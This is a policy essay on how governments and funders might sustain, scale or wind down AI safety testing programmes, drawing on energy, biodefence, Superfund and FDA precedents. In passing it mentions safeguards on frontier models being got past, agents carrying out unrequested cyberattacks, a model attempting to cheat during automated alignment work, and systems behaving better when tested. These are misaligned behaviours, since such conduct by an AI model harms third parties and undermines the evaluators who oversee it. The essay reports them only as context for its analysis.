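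For example, the record might state that experts can get past the safeguards on most frontier models within a day. If independent teams later spend months trying to do so on several companies' models and fail, the danger has probably fallen. Fewer newspaper articles about AI, or a new minister with other interests, are no evidence either way. It also helps to ask whether the finding would have persuaded the same officials in the month after a serious accident. If they would have dismissed it then, something other than the finding is probably influencing them now.

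The most tempting evidence is that nothing bad has happened. Suppose officials think it equally likely that the danger is high, with a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, or low, with a 1% chance. After five quiet years they should think the high danger 38% likely. That is a real change but a modest one. If the programme has been preventing four out of five incidents, the same five years tell them much less, and the figure should fall only from 50% to 48%. A well-designed test can be more informative than years of calm. If a dangerous system would pass it 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, a single pass lowers the figure from 50% to 25%. (This assumes that the system doesn't behave better because it is being tested.)

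Loss of interest among specialists deserves more weight than loss of interest among the public, because specialists sometimes leave a problem when they have solved it, though they also leave when grants run out. Asking those who left why they did, and checking whether they left before or after the funding ended, would help to separate the two explanations. Staff still employed by the programme and companies that want less testing are poor sources on whether the programme is needed.

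A proposal that fails this test may still be right. Officials who have simply lost interest in a programme can be right to close it if it was never much use. They should then make that case, because a programme that doesn't work calls for a different remedy from a danger that has passed. Proposals to expand need the same scrutiny, since a frightening headline can raise people's estimate of q as easily, and with as little reason, as a quiet year can lower it.

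### The case for stopping some AI safety programmes

Someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still want to close some of the programmes meant to make it safer. A testing programme, for example, reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results. If companies release their models regardless of the results, and no official has the power or the will to object, the programme prevents nothing, and keeping it ready for the next emergency wastes money. Real-options theory doesn't justify keeping it either, because the option to use an ineffective programme later has no value.

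A weak safety programme can increase risk as well as waste money. If its test has fallen so far behind the models that dangerous ones pass, a company can still cite the result, and a regulator who trusts the test may not look any further. Ending the test could then reduce risk. Some safety research may also help companies build more capable systems, and its benefits would then have to outweigh the risk from those systems.

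Poor programmes also keep good people from more useful work. Few specialists can design a convincing test of a frontier model, so having twenty of them in a team whose reports nobody reads is a serious loss to every other team. If the programme closed, they could probably move straight to similar work, unlike the energy specialists of the 1980s, and most of their know-how would survive. That makes the usual argument against stopping, that expertise will be lost, much weaker.

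Finally, almost any programme might be needed one day, so its supporters can defend it as insurance, as supporters of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation did. A funder who accepts this argument every time will have no money left for new ideas. Governments may also hesitate to start programmes they can never end. Companies worry about being tied to outdated measures too, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its safety commitments flexible.

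These arguments are convincing when applied to a particular test, project or duplicate team, but much less so when applied to a country's whole capacity to test AI models. Results may go unused because the testers lack authority, and giving them that authority could cost less than closing the centre and rebuilding it later. Duplication also has some value, because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes and carry on if a government closes or silences the first.

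There is also little sign that the need for testing has eased. Since June 2026 the American centre has published assessments of three new Chinese models. For such work q is close to 100%, and on the invented figures closure would cost 90, a core team 27 and full operation 10. Attention to AI testing usually falls while the need for it continues, so a core team would be too small for the work. The strongest candidates for closure are programmes whose own staff can't name a decision that their results have changed or would change.

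A funder that decides to stop can limit the losses by stopping in stages. It can end the project first and offer the staff other work on AI safety, while keeping the security clearances and the agreements with companies in force for another year. It should also name a person outside the programme to watch for signs that the work is needed again, and agree with that person on a trigger for reopening. It has to do this before the staff leave, because they are the ones who know what to watch for.

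## Choosing how fast to spend

A funder that decides to continue must then choose how fast to spend. Gradual growth suits a field that has time to train its own specialists. It avoids the extra cost of hurried hiring, leaves fewer trainees without jobs when growth ends, and lets the funder learn from early projects before paying for later ones. Countercyclical funding suits a field that other funders keep abandoning, because it supplies money when they withdraw theirs. A surge makes sense if the money won't be available next year, or if the danger is so close that slower spending would come too late.

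### Spending more when interest falls

Nemet and colleagues want the government to fix in advance both the trigger and the policies that follow. Once the trigger's conditions are met, officials would no longer have complete discretion over whether to act.

Their illustration uses the price of oil. Under a rule they call arbitrary, a countercyclical period begins when the average price for the year is below the levels of the previous three to six years. The rule would have applied in 1977–78, 1984–99 and 2012–14. It would not have applied in 2000–04, when oil was historically cheap but getting more expensive. During countercyclical periods, the government might spend more on energy research, or raise the gasoline tax as gasoline got cheaper. It could also tie the tax credit for low-carbon electricity to the price of natural gas, so that the credit rose as that price fell. The actual credit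 ran for about 18 months at a time, and Congress often let it lapse.

The rule would have worked unevenly. In 1977 and 1978 it would have added money to an American research programme that was already near its peak. It would not have added money again until 1984, two years after Reagan's first deep cut. The next period lasted sixteen years, long enough that the extra spending would look like a permanent programme and need permanent revenue.

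A steady policy would be simpler, and Nemet and colleagues agree that it would be better than the usual boom and bust. They prefer the countercyclical version because it can respond to new information, counteracts the temptation to backtrack in a lull, and costs less. When companies are cutting back, a government doesn't have to outbid them for scientists. But AI safety specialists will become cheaper only if the whole industry shrinks, not if the public loses interest in AI risk while companies keep expanding.

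Nemet and colleagues admit that politics is the main difficulty, since the government would have to do the most when voters care least. They answer that the United States has kept up long-term commitments to social security and highways. Unlike AI safety research, those programmes have millions of users who would notice a cut.

### What could trigger extra money for AI safety

Nemet and colleagues wrote only about energy. Applying their idea to AI safety is speculative and so far untested, and the figures here are invented.

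With no market price to follow, a funder might use the ratio of safety spending to spending on making AI more capable as a guide. Companies could easily game this ratio, because much of their work fits either label. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, and a company can count the whole cost as safety spending.

The ratio can mislead even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose an industry spends 10 on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, a ratio of 1%. In a slump, it cuts capability spending by half and safety spending by 40%. The ratio rises to 1.2%, so a fund that pays only when the ratio falls would pay nothing, despite the cut to safety spending. A boom creates the reverse problem. If capability spending doubles every year, a fund that promises to hold the ratio steady must ensure that safety spending doubles too.

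Incident counts seem to measure the danger more directly, but it isn't obvious whether spending should rise or fall as incidents increase. Spending more when incidents rise means following the headlines, while spending more when they fall may mean paying for a problem that someone has solved. Small counts are also noisy. If serious incidents average four a year, chance alone will produce two or fewer in about 24% of years.

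Companies can keep the count of reported incidents down by not disclosing them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed requiring AI companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) supports the idea. Such a law would probably raise the count in its first year even if AI systems had become no more dangerous.

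Public attention is a more natural trigger for countercyclical funding, because budgets tend to fall after attention does. A funder could measure it by counting newspaper articles or repeating a poll question. But companies can fill the news with AI stories unrelated to safety, and an official who doesn't want to pay can choose search terms that keep the count high. Counts can also fall because vocabulary changes, as a count of "artificial intelligence" in American government documents would have after Trump's "Super Intelligence" order.

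Measuring the loss that the fund exists to replace may work better. For example, if safety funding from everyone else falls below its inflation-adjusted average for the previous three years, the fund could pay half the difference. If the average was 100 and funding drops to 70, the fund pays 15. This rule would respond in the first year of a cut. Paying only half gives other funders less reason to withdraw and let the fund replace their money. The rule still depends on honest accounts of what counts as safety work.

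Anthropic already has a numerical trigger, but it concerns the pace of research, not the safety budget. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's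 Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 could decide whether a fund pays out, even though it hardly affects the danger. A funder can reduce this problem by making payments rise gradually with the measure instead of starting at a single number. The funder should also have someone other than the recipient do the measuring.

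### Money offered after a shock

The case for a surge draws on research into how problems reach a government's agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that awareness of a problem, ideas for solving it, and the political mood usually develop separately. When they come together, a policy window opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as writing that people who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

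A disaster can create a brief opportunity for policy change. Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* and found that most of them changed the dominant issues on the agenda. But getting attention is easier than getting a new policy. Birkland (2019) warns in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that a focusing event may change nothing. He looks for its effects over the following two years, and some fade much sooner.

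The kind of harm a disaster does affects the policy response. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage, and public outrage ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up spills. Birkland finds that the Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results because its effects were harder to see and nuclear politics was already polarised.

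AI incidents so far look more like Three Mile Island. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident helped convince Amodei that the industry must slow down, but the American testing centre's budget did not increase that autumn.

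Birkland observes that opponents of a new policy can try to slow the debate until alarm gives way to discussion of the policy's cost. An offer to increase spending gradually may therefore be either sincere or a polite refusal.

The value of a gradual offer depends on how likely it is to last. A promise of 10 a year for five years totals 50 if every payment arrives. If the first payment is certain but each later year brings a 25% chance that the funder drops the programme for good, the expected total is only about 30.5. A programme should then prefer a single payment of 31 today, provided that it can keep what it doesn't spend. If the yearly risk is 10%, the expected total is about 41, and the programme should prefer the promise.

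Being ready also matters because, in Kingdon's account, a window opens only if somebody already has a solution to offer. A team that starts planning after a disaster will probably finish after interest has faded. A safety programme can prepare during a lull by writing a costed expansion plan that lists the people it would hire and the equipment it would rent. Without such a plan, surge money tends to go to whatever can absorb it, as it did in the crash programmes for synthetic fuel.

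### Saving from good years for bad ones

A programme can accept money quickly without spending it quickly. Suppose income is 14 a year for three years while attention is high, then 6 a year for three years. The total is 60, enough to spend 10 a year for all six years.

| Year | Income | Spending | Reserve at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
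| 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

Without the reserve, the programme would spend 14 a year and then have to cut by 57%. (The example leaves out interest and inflation, and it assumes that the reserve belongs to somebody who can't be made to give it back.)

The plan works only if the lull is no longer than expected. If it lasts five years, spending 10 a year would require 20 from a reserve of 12, a shortfall of 8. Spending 9 a year from the start would build a reserve of 15, enough to cover all five years. If the lull ended after three years, 6 would be left over.

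Nobody knows at the start how long a lull will last. A cautious rule is to spend each year's income plus a third of whatever remains in the reserve. With a starting reserve of 12, the programme would spend 10, 8.7, 7.8, 7.2 and 6.8 over five lean years. The programme shrinks, but the reserve never runs out and staff have time to plan. A reserve of this size could not cover a lull like the sixteen years of cheap oil, which would need a reserve of 64.

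### If the danger is a year or two away

Smoothing has a serious drawback if the danger arrives soon. If AI systems become capable of catastrophic harm at the end of the second year, the programme in the example will still have 8 of its 28 unspent. Gradual growth has the same drawback because it postpones most of the work.

This objection became much stronger during 2026. After eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are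 included. Outsiders can't determine how large the speedup is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Five days later, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their predictions earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that a company will probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

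Their forecasts had changed considerably within a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved one forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Under their most aggressive model in August, the pace of progress they inferred from METR's report in November had less than a 4% chance.

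These changeable forecasts can still be useful to a funder because their errors have mostly been in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

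The better choice of project can depend on when the danger is likely to arrive. Suppose that a one-year project would prevent harm worth 10, and a five-year project costing the same would prevent harm worth 30. If there is a 90% chance that the danger will not arrive within a year, the one-year project has an expected value of 9. The five-year project is better only if there is more than a 30% chance that the danger will not arrive within five years.

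Someone who accepts the November forecasts would probably put that chance below 30%, unless they expected governments to slow AI development considerably. The measures companies have announced so far wouldn't slow it that much. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. A rule making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months.

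The comparison undervalues slow projects because it treats the danger as arriving on a single date, after which nothing helps. If the first dangerous systems cause damage but not an irreversible catastrophe, a testing centre that opens in the fifth year will still have plenty to do.

Cook and Corlouer (2022) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about speed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They modelled a single funder trying to raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most work, turns out well. Each year the funder divides its money between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return. In most cases the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of capital a year, while funders at the time were spending at most 3%. The highest rate applied if AGI was likely by about 2030 and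 making it safe was hard. If making it safe was equally hard but AGI was expected around 2050, the best rate was about 5% to 6.5%.

The main conclusion, that funders should spend faster if AGI is close, has held up well, but the inputs have not. The estimate of the money available to the wider community of donors was $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the next month. A donor's unspent wealth is evidently not the same as a reserve. The model also barely allowed for AI speeding up safety research.

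Cook and Corlouer gave the funder a reason to hold some money back. In some versions of their model, the funder learns from a "fire alarm" exactly when AGI will arrive. When the alarm came a year ahead and the funder could spend a fifth of its money in that time, the value of the best plan rose by 56%. A real alarm may be ambiguous. In November 2026 Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A funder that waits for everyone to agree will probably wait too long, so it should release part of its reserve while the evidence is still disputed.

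### When AI does some of the research

AI could also speed up safety research, which would weaken the argument for five-year programmes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. It repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a small model and tested the result. Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

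Anthropic then had a weaker Claude model try to improve the safety scores of an early version of a stronger one. In 60 hours, the weaker model closed 65% of the gap between those scores and a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released had closed 72% of it. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the transcripts from the main experiment. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

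These problems suited automation because public tests already existed for them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over experiments before conceptual work, which has no clear signs of progress. Conceptual work includes deciding what a safe system should be like and how to measure that. As experiments become easier to run, good measures become more valuable, which increases the need for people who can design them. Lifland doubts that AI-assisted research will show within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI safe.

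The part of a project that AI doesn't speed up limits how much automation can help. If AI does 60% of a five-year project ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project still lasts 2.3 years. Even if AI did its part instantly, that would save only another 0.3 years. The part that AI doesn't speed up is larger for a regulator, because faster experiments don't shorten security vetting, negotiations with companies or court cases.

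Automation also changes which spending can safely increase for a short time. A funder can rent computers for automated experiments this year and stop next year with little waste. It therefore makes sense to spend quickly on computing and on tests that will be ready within months. It also makes sense to start the slow human work at once, but to expand it only as far as the funder can sustain.

This also reduces the reserve a programme needs. Suppose that in the earlier example staff and basic equipment cost 7 a year, and everything else is rented computing. With an income of 6 a year in the lull, a reserve of 5 would be enough to keep the staff for five years. The programme could then spend 37 in the first three years instead of 30, and when attention faded it would cut rented computing before staff.

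## Making government funding last

A reserve can keep a programme running through a lull in funding, but government bodies can rarely keep one because finance ministries and legislatures take back unspent money. Governments have tried other ways to protect slow work: a statute, money provided years ahead, a dedicated tax or fee, a multi-year settlement and an independent body. Each has weaknesses, usually because it blocks one way of cutting a programme but leaves another open.

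### Money provided ten years ahead

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted drugs and vaccines against agents such as anthrax and smallpox. Companies had little reason to develop them because the government would be the main customer and might lose interest before the products were ready. Congress responded in 2004 by creating Project BioShield, which let the health department sign a contract for a stated quantity at a stated price up to ten years before delivery.

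A ten-year funding promise is more credible if the money has already been appropriated. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that the BioShield Act authorised up to $5.593 billion for 2004 to 2013 but appropriated nothing. A separate spending act provided the whole sum in advance. The health department could commit up to $3.418 billion of it in the first five years and whatever remained in the next five.

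Money provided this way doesn't need a new vote every year, so it can survive a loss of interest. But later Congresses can cancel or redirect anything the department has not yet committed. They removed $2.291 billion, or 41%, of the Project BioShield fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

| Years | Amount taken | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | $25 million | Cancelled |
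| 2009–2013 | $1,825 million | Developing similar products |
| 2010 | $304 million | Basic research on biodefence and new diseases |
| 2009 | $137 million | Pandemic influenza |

Congress took less than half a percent of the BioShield fund in the first five years, which is good protection for a project with a five-year lead time. About four-fifths of the total it eventually took went to developing the same kinds of product that the fund was meant to buy. Much of this was therefore a change of method, and it may have been sensible, because a guaranteed customer is little use to a company that can't finish its product. For example, the first BioShield contract, worth $879 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine, and the government ended it in 2006 because the company, VaxGen, had missed a milestone.

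Money committed under signed contracts was the safest part of the fund. The department committed about $3.3 billion, and Congress took the rest. A programme with advance funding should therefore sign staff contracts and leases early, although this makes it harder to change plans later.

When the ten years ended, BioShield went back to yearly funding. Congress had authorised up to $2.8 billion for the next five years, or $560 million a year, but it provided $255 million for 2014. That was about a quarter less than the department had been committing in an average year. Funding later recovered to around $800 million a year by the early 2020s. Annual votes did not reduce funding in the long run, but a company deciding in 2014 whether to start a ten-year project could not have known that.

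### A tax that lapsed

A dedicated tax gives a programme its own income, so it doesn't have to compete with schools or defence for money. Congress created one in 1980 for Superfund, which cleans up toxic sites when no responsible company can pay. The tax fell on oil and chemicals, and Congress extended it to corporate income in 1986.

Congress let these taxes expire at the end of 1995. The accumulated money lasted until 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), and general revenue then paid for most of the work. Congress restored the chemical tax in November 2021, at double the old rates, and the oil tax in 2022. An opinion piece in Tax Notes (2021) attributed a considerable slowdown in cleanups after 1995 to patchy funding. The easiest sites may also have been cleaned up first, which would have slowed cleanups even with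 steady funding.

The new version is better protected in one respect. Under the old system, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not spend the tax money until Congress appropriated it each year. A December 2022 law makes each year's receipts available the following year without another vote (EPA 2025). The oil tax is also permanent and rises with inflation, but the chemical tax expires again at the end of 2031.

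The government forecast $2.55 billion in revenue for 2024 but later estimated that it would collect only $1.21 billion. The oil tax was expected to bring in 85% of its forecast and the chemical tax 28%. One difficulty with the chemical tax is working out how much of an imported substance consists of taxable chemicals. A tax on AI training could run into similar trouble, because companies and officials may disagree about which computing counts.

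Dedicated money can also replace ordinary money instead of adding to it. Congress had been appropriating roughly $1.2 billion a year from the Superfund trust fund, about as much as the restored taxes were expected to raise. For 2025, EPA asked for no ordinary appropriation for its emergency cleanup and enforcement programmes, because it expected tax receipts to pay for them. It asked for only $300 million for long-term cleanup. Replacing one source of money with another relieves pressure on the general budget but does little for polluted sites.

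### A fund without a repository

Under a 1982 law, American nuclear power companies paid into the Nuclear Waste Fund for the disposal of their used fuel, and the Energy Department promised to start collecting the fuel by 1998. The fund has never lacked money, but the department still has not built a permanent repository.

By September 2025 the balance had reached $51.4 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Investments earned about $1.9 billion that year, while the department spent $22 million on the whole waste programme, including only $2 million on the first repository. The repository stalled for political reasons. Nevada fought the proposed site at Yucca Mountain, and President Barack Obama's administration abandoned it around 2010. The department also couldn't spend money from the fund unless Congress appropriated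 it, and Congress stopped doing so for the repository.

In November 2013 a federal court in effect ordered the department to stop charging the fee. Cawley (2015) told a congressional committee that the court found no legal justification for collecting money for disposal without an identifiable disposal plan. In May 2014 the department stopped collecting the fee, which had been bringing in about $750 million a year.

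The contracts let companies sue over the uncollected fuel and win damages, but the damages did not produce a repository. GAO's *Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2021) reports that the government had paid $8.6 billion by 2020, and GAO projects that total liability will reach $61.9 billion by 2030. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure* points out that the damages come from a separate government fund for court judgments, so they don't reduce the Energy Department's budget. The department therefore has less reason to hurry than a private company that had to pay the damages itself.

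Most of the experts GAO interviewed wanted Congress to restructure the fund so that money would arrive reliably, and to create a process for choosing sites with local consent. Better funding rules would not have been enough without a site. An AI institute could face a similar problem if it had plenty of money but companies would not let it test their models.

### Fees from companies under review

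Fees have worked much better for drug reviews, where they pay for staff who are plainly doing the work. Since 1992, companies seeking approval for a medicine have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and long delays shortened. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs and have helped keep reviewers at work during government shutdowns.

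The FDA sets its fee rates each year to reach a revenue target, so a bad forecast harms it less than it harmed Superfund. The law also lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps up its own contribution, which makes it harder for fees to replace ordinary funding.

The main worry is industry influence. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so reviewers have no direct financial reason to approve it. Companies are more likely to exert pressure through the renewal of the fee law, which expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including deadlines for reviews. If the law lapsed, the FDA might have to dismiss many reviewers.

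Evidence that the deadlines caused harm is disputed. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems after approval than other drugs. The FDA challenged the analysis. Patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late, so a fair judgement of the deadlines has to count the benefit of faster reviews.

Industry influence would be a greater danger for an AI institute than for the FDA. The FDA charges many companies, and none can legally sell a new medicine without the agency's approval. An AI institute would depend on a handful of frontier developers, and where testing is voluntary, they could refuse access as well as lobby against the fee. Charging for each test would also give the institute a reason to please the developers it tests. A levy on every frontier developer, whether or not it is tested,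 would weaken that incentive.

### Britain's settlement for its AI institute

Britain protects its AI Security Institute's funding with a multi-year settlement. The finance ministry normally sets departments' budgets for several years in a spending review, and each department then divides its share. Parliament still votes on the money annually, but a government with a majority can usually win that vote.

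This replaces several budget fights with one. If each of four yearly rounds has a 10% chance of a damaging cut, the chance of at least one such cut is 34%. A single review is safer only if its own risk is lower than that and the government then keeps to the result. A review also sets the budget according to the level of interest at the time, which is a disadvantage if the work later becomes more urgent.

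DSIT (2025), the plan of the science department that runs the institute, gives it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. A footnote says the money is "to maintain current operations", but the budget falls by 9% after the first year, even before inflation, and then stays flat while costs rise.

| Yearly rise in costs | What £60 million in 2029/30 buys, in 2025/26 prices | Change from £66 million |
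|---|---|---|
| 0% | £60.0 million | −9% |
| 2% | £55.4 million | −16% |
| 3% | £53.3 million | −19% |
| 5% | £49.4 million | −25% |

If general inflation is 2%, the institute loses about a sixth of its purchasing power. It would need about £71 million in 2029/30 to avoid a loss. The last row may be closer to the institute's experience, since the institute competes with AI companies for staff.

The footnote could still be accurate. The 2025/26 budget may have included one-off costs, in which case £60 million could at first pay for the same regular work. The table also covers only research and development money, and the institute may have other income. But the institute could not maintain the same operations on flat funding for four years unless it became more efficient or AI took over some of its testing.

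The settlement's yearly figures are also not fixed. DSIT calls them a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that isn't delivering as expected. A new government usually holds its own spending review. The AI Security Institute's website still advertises "£66m in funding per financial year and long-term resourcing commitments", but £66m is more than is planned for any year after 2025/26.

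Even so, the institute is in a much stronger position than its American counterpart. It can offer a researcher a three-year post knowing roughly how the government intends to pay for it.

### Independence from ministers

DSIT's plan raises the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research, from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. That agency has its own statute, under which ministers can't dissolve it in its first ten years, whereas the AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Independence may have had little to do with the increase, however, since ministers who created a new agency would probably want it to grow anyway.

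Independence mainly protects a public body's decisions from political orders. A law can give the body's head a fixed term, limit the reasons for dismissal, or let the body publish without a minister's permission. Independence works less well when a government can appoint a new head who doesn't want the body to do its job.

Exempting an agency from yearly appropriations can protect its funding from Congress, but not from a director who declines to request it. The American Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has such an exemption because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will. In February 2025 a new acting director ordered staff to stop most work and declined to take the next instalment of money.

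Independence also has drawbacks. Ministers may ignore the results of a testing body that is independent of them, and the body may lose access to secret intelligence. For AI, it makes sense to keep the testers inside government, where they can handle classified information, while protecting their right to report what they find.

### The bill to put the American centre into law

The American centre has no statute of its own. Its leadership has changed often, and some of its publications have been halted. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a statute. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version prepared for the committee's debate, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre within NIST and appoint a director within three months.

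The text lists the centre's duties, including testing both American and foreign models, so that a later secretary could not simply drop them. It also gives the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The protection for published results is weaker. The director "may" publish an evaluation if that seems appropriate, and a company's information stays secret unless the company agrees to release it. The text doesn't give the director a fixed term or stop a superior from ordering the director to stay silent. Companies would still choose whether to submit their models, and governments could not regulate them using what they submitted. The ban on regulatory use would probably encourage companies to cooperate, but it would make the results less useful to a regulator.

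The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, double the maximum the centre could receive in 2026. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored it, called this "insufficient", according to Roll Call. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because he accepted that nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

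Obernolte also withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside the normal rules on pay and recruitment. The limit is badly drafted and, read literally, might cover every appointment the section allows. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, and the limit could make it hard for the American centre to grow to a similar size even with a bigger budget.

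These sums are authorisations, which only give Congress's spending committees a figure to aim at. The centre cannot spend the money until Congress passes a separate appropriation. In BioShield's first year of annual funding, Congress provided about 46% of the average it had authorised. The same share of $20 million would be about $9 million, slightly less than the centre's ceiling for 2026.

The spending process for fiscal year 2027 was late. On 12 November, the Senate's draft for the Commerce Department, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee document. The government was running on a stopgap law set to expire on 11 December, and *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Stand Up for Science Foundation) described funding levels as unsettled.

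The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then has to start again.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a broader AI law that would give the centre a statutory basis. But the draft would override many state AI laws, which could draw the centre into a much more divisive argument. The smaller bill's unanimous committee vote therefore doesn't mean the broader one will pass, even though both contain the same provision for the centre.

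### Sunset dates and reviews

Any arrangement that keeps funding going after interest fades may also keep it going after the work is no longer needed. A testing body might go on checking for a safety problem that engineers have already solved, and its staff and suppliers would have good reasons to defend it. Later voters may also object to paying for a promise they never supported.

Ordinary commitment devices limit later voters less than this objection implies. A legislature can repeal a statute or cancel advance funding with a normal vote, as later Congresses did with part of the BioShield money. Opponents have to act openly and win a majority, which seems a fair requirement for closing a public body. Contracts are harder to escape. American taxpayers are still paying for promises about nuclear waste that the government made in the 1980s and did not keep. An AI institute that needs long-term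 staff and computing should therefore avoid contracts longer than about three years.

H.R. 9363 deals with the objection through a sunset date, under which the section on the centre would expire five years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it. Building full capacity may take about that long, so Congress would have to renew the centre just as it became fully useful. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would also expire less than three months into the last year for which it authorises money, in December 2031.

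A scheduled review is gentler than a sunset. Lawmakers must examine the body by a certain date, but it continues unless they vote to end it. The difference matters most when lawmakers do nothing. Superfund's taxes, for example, lapsed for about 26 years without anyone having to show that the toxic sites were clean.

If a busy legislature renews a useful body four times out of five, the body has only a 51% chance of surviving three sunsets. If the same legislature closes a useless body at one review in five, that body also has a 51% chance of surviving three reviews. A sunset is therefore better for a power that would do harm if it lasted too long, such as a right to demand companies' secrets, while a review is better for staff and facilities that take years to replace.

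As a compromise, the law could reduce the institute to its core team for two years, instead of closing it, if lawmakers miss the deadline. Supporters would still have to make their case, but a crowded legislative calendar would not destroy capacity that is expensive to rebuild. The government's independent auditor should carry out the review, since the institute and the companies it tests both have a stake in the result.

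### Funding a 100-person institute

Suppose a government wants to set up an evaluation institute with 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. Staff would cost £25 million, or £250,000 each, including pensions, offices and support. Rented computing would cost £15 million, secure sites £5 million and outside specialists another £5 million. These figures are invented but plausible. The British institute plans to spend £60 million a year with more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations teams, and it has priority access to the government's own computers.

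The institute would get its money from two places:

- The legislature provides £35 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Each budget covers the year two years ahead, so that when a year begins, the money for that year and the next is already law.
- Frontier developers pay a levy of £15 million a year in total. The tax authority collects it from all of them by a fixed formula, and the institute can spend it without another vote.

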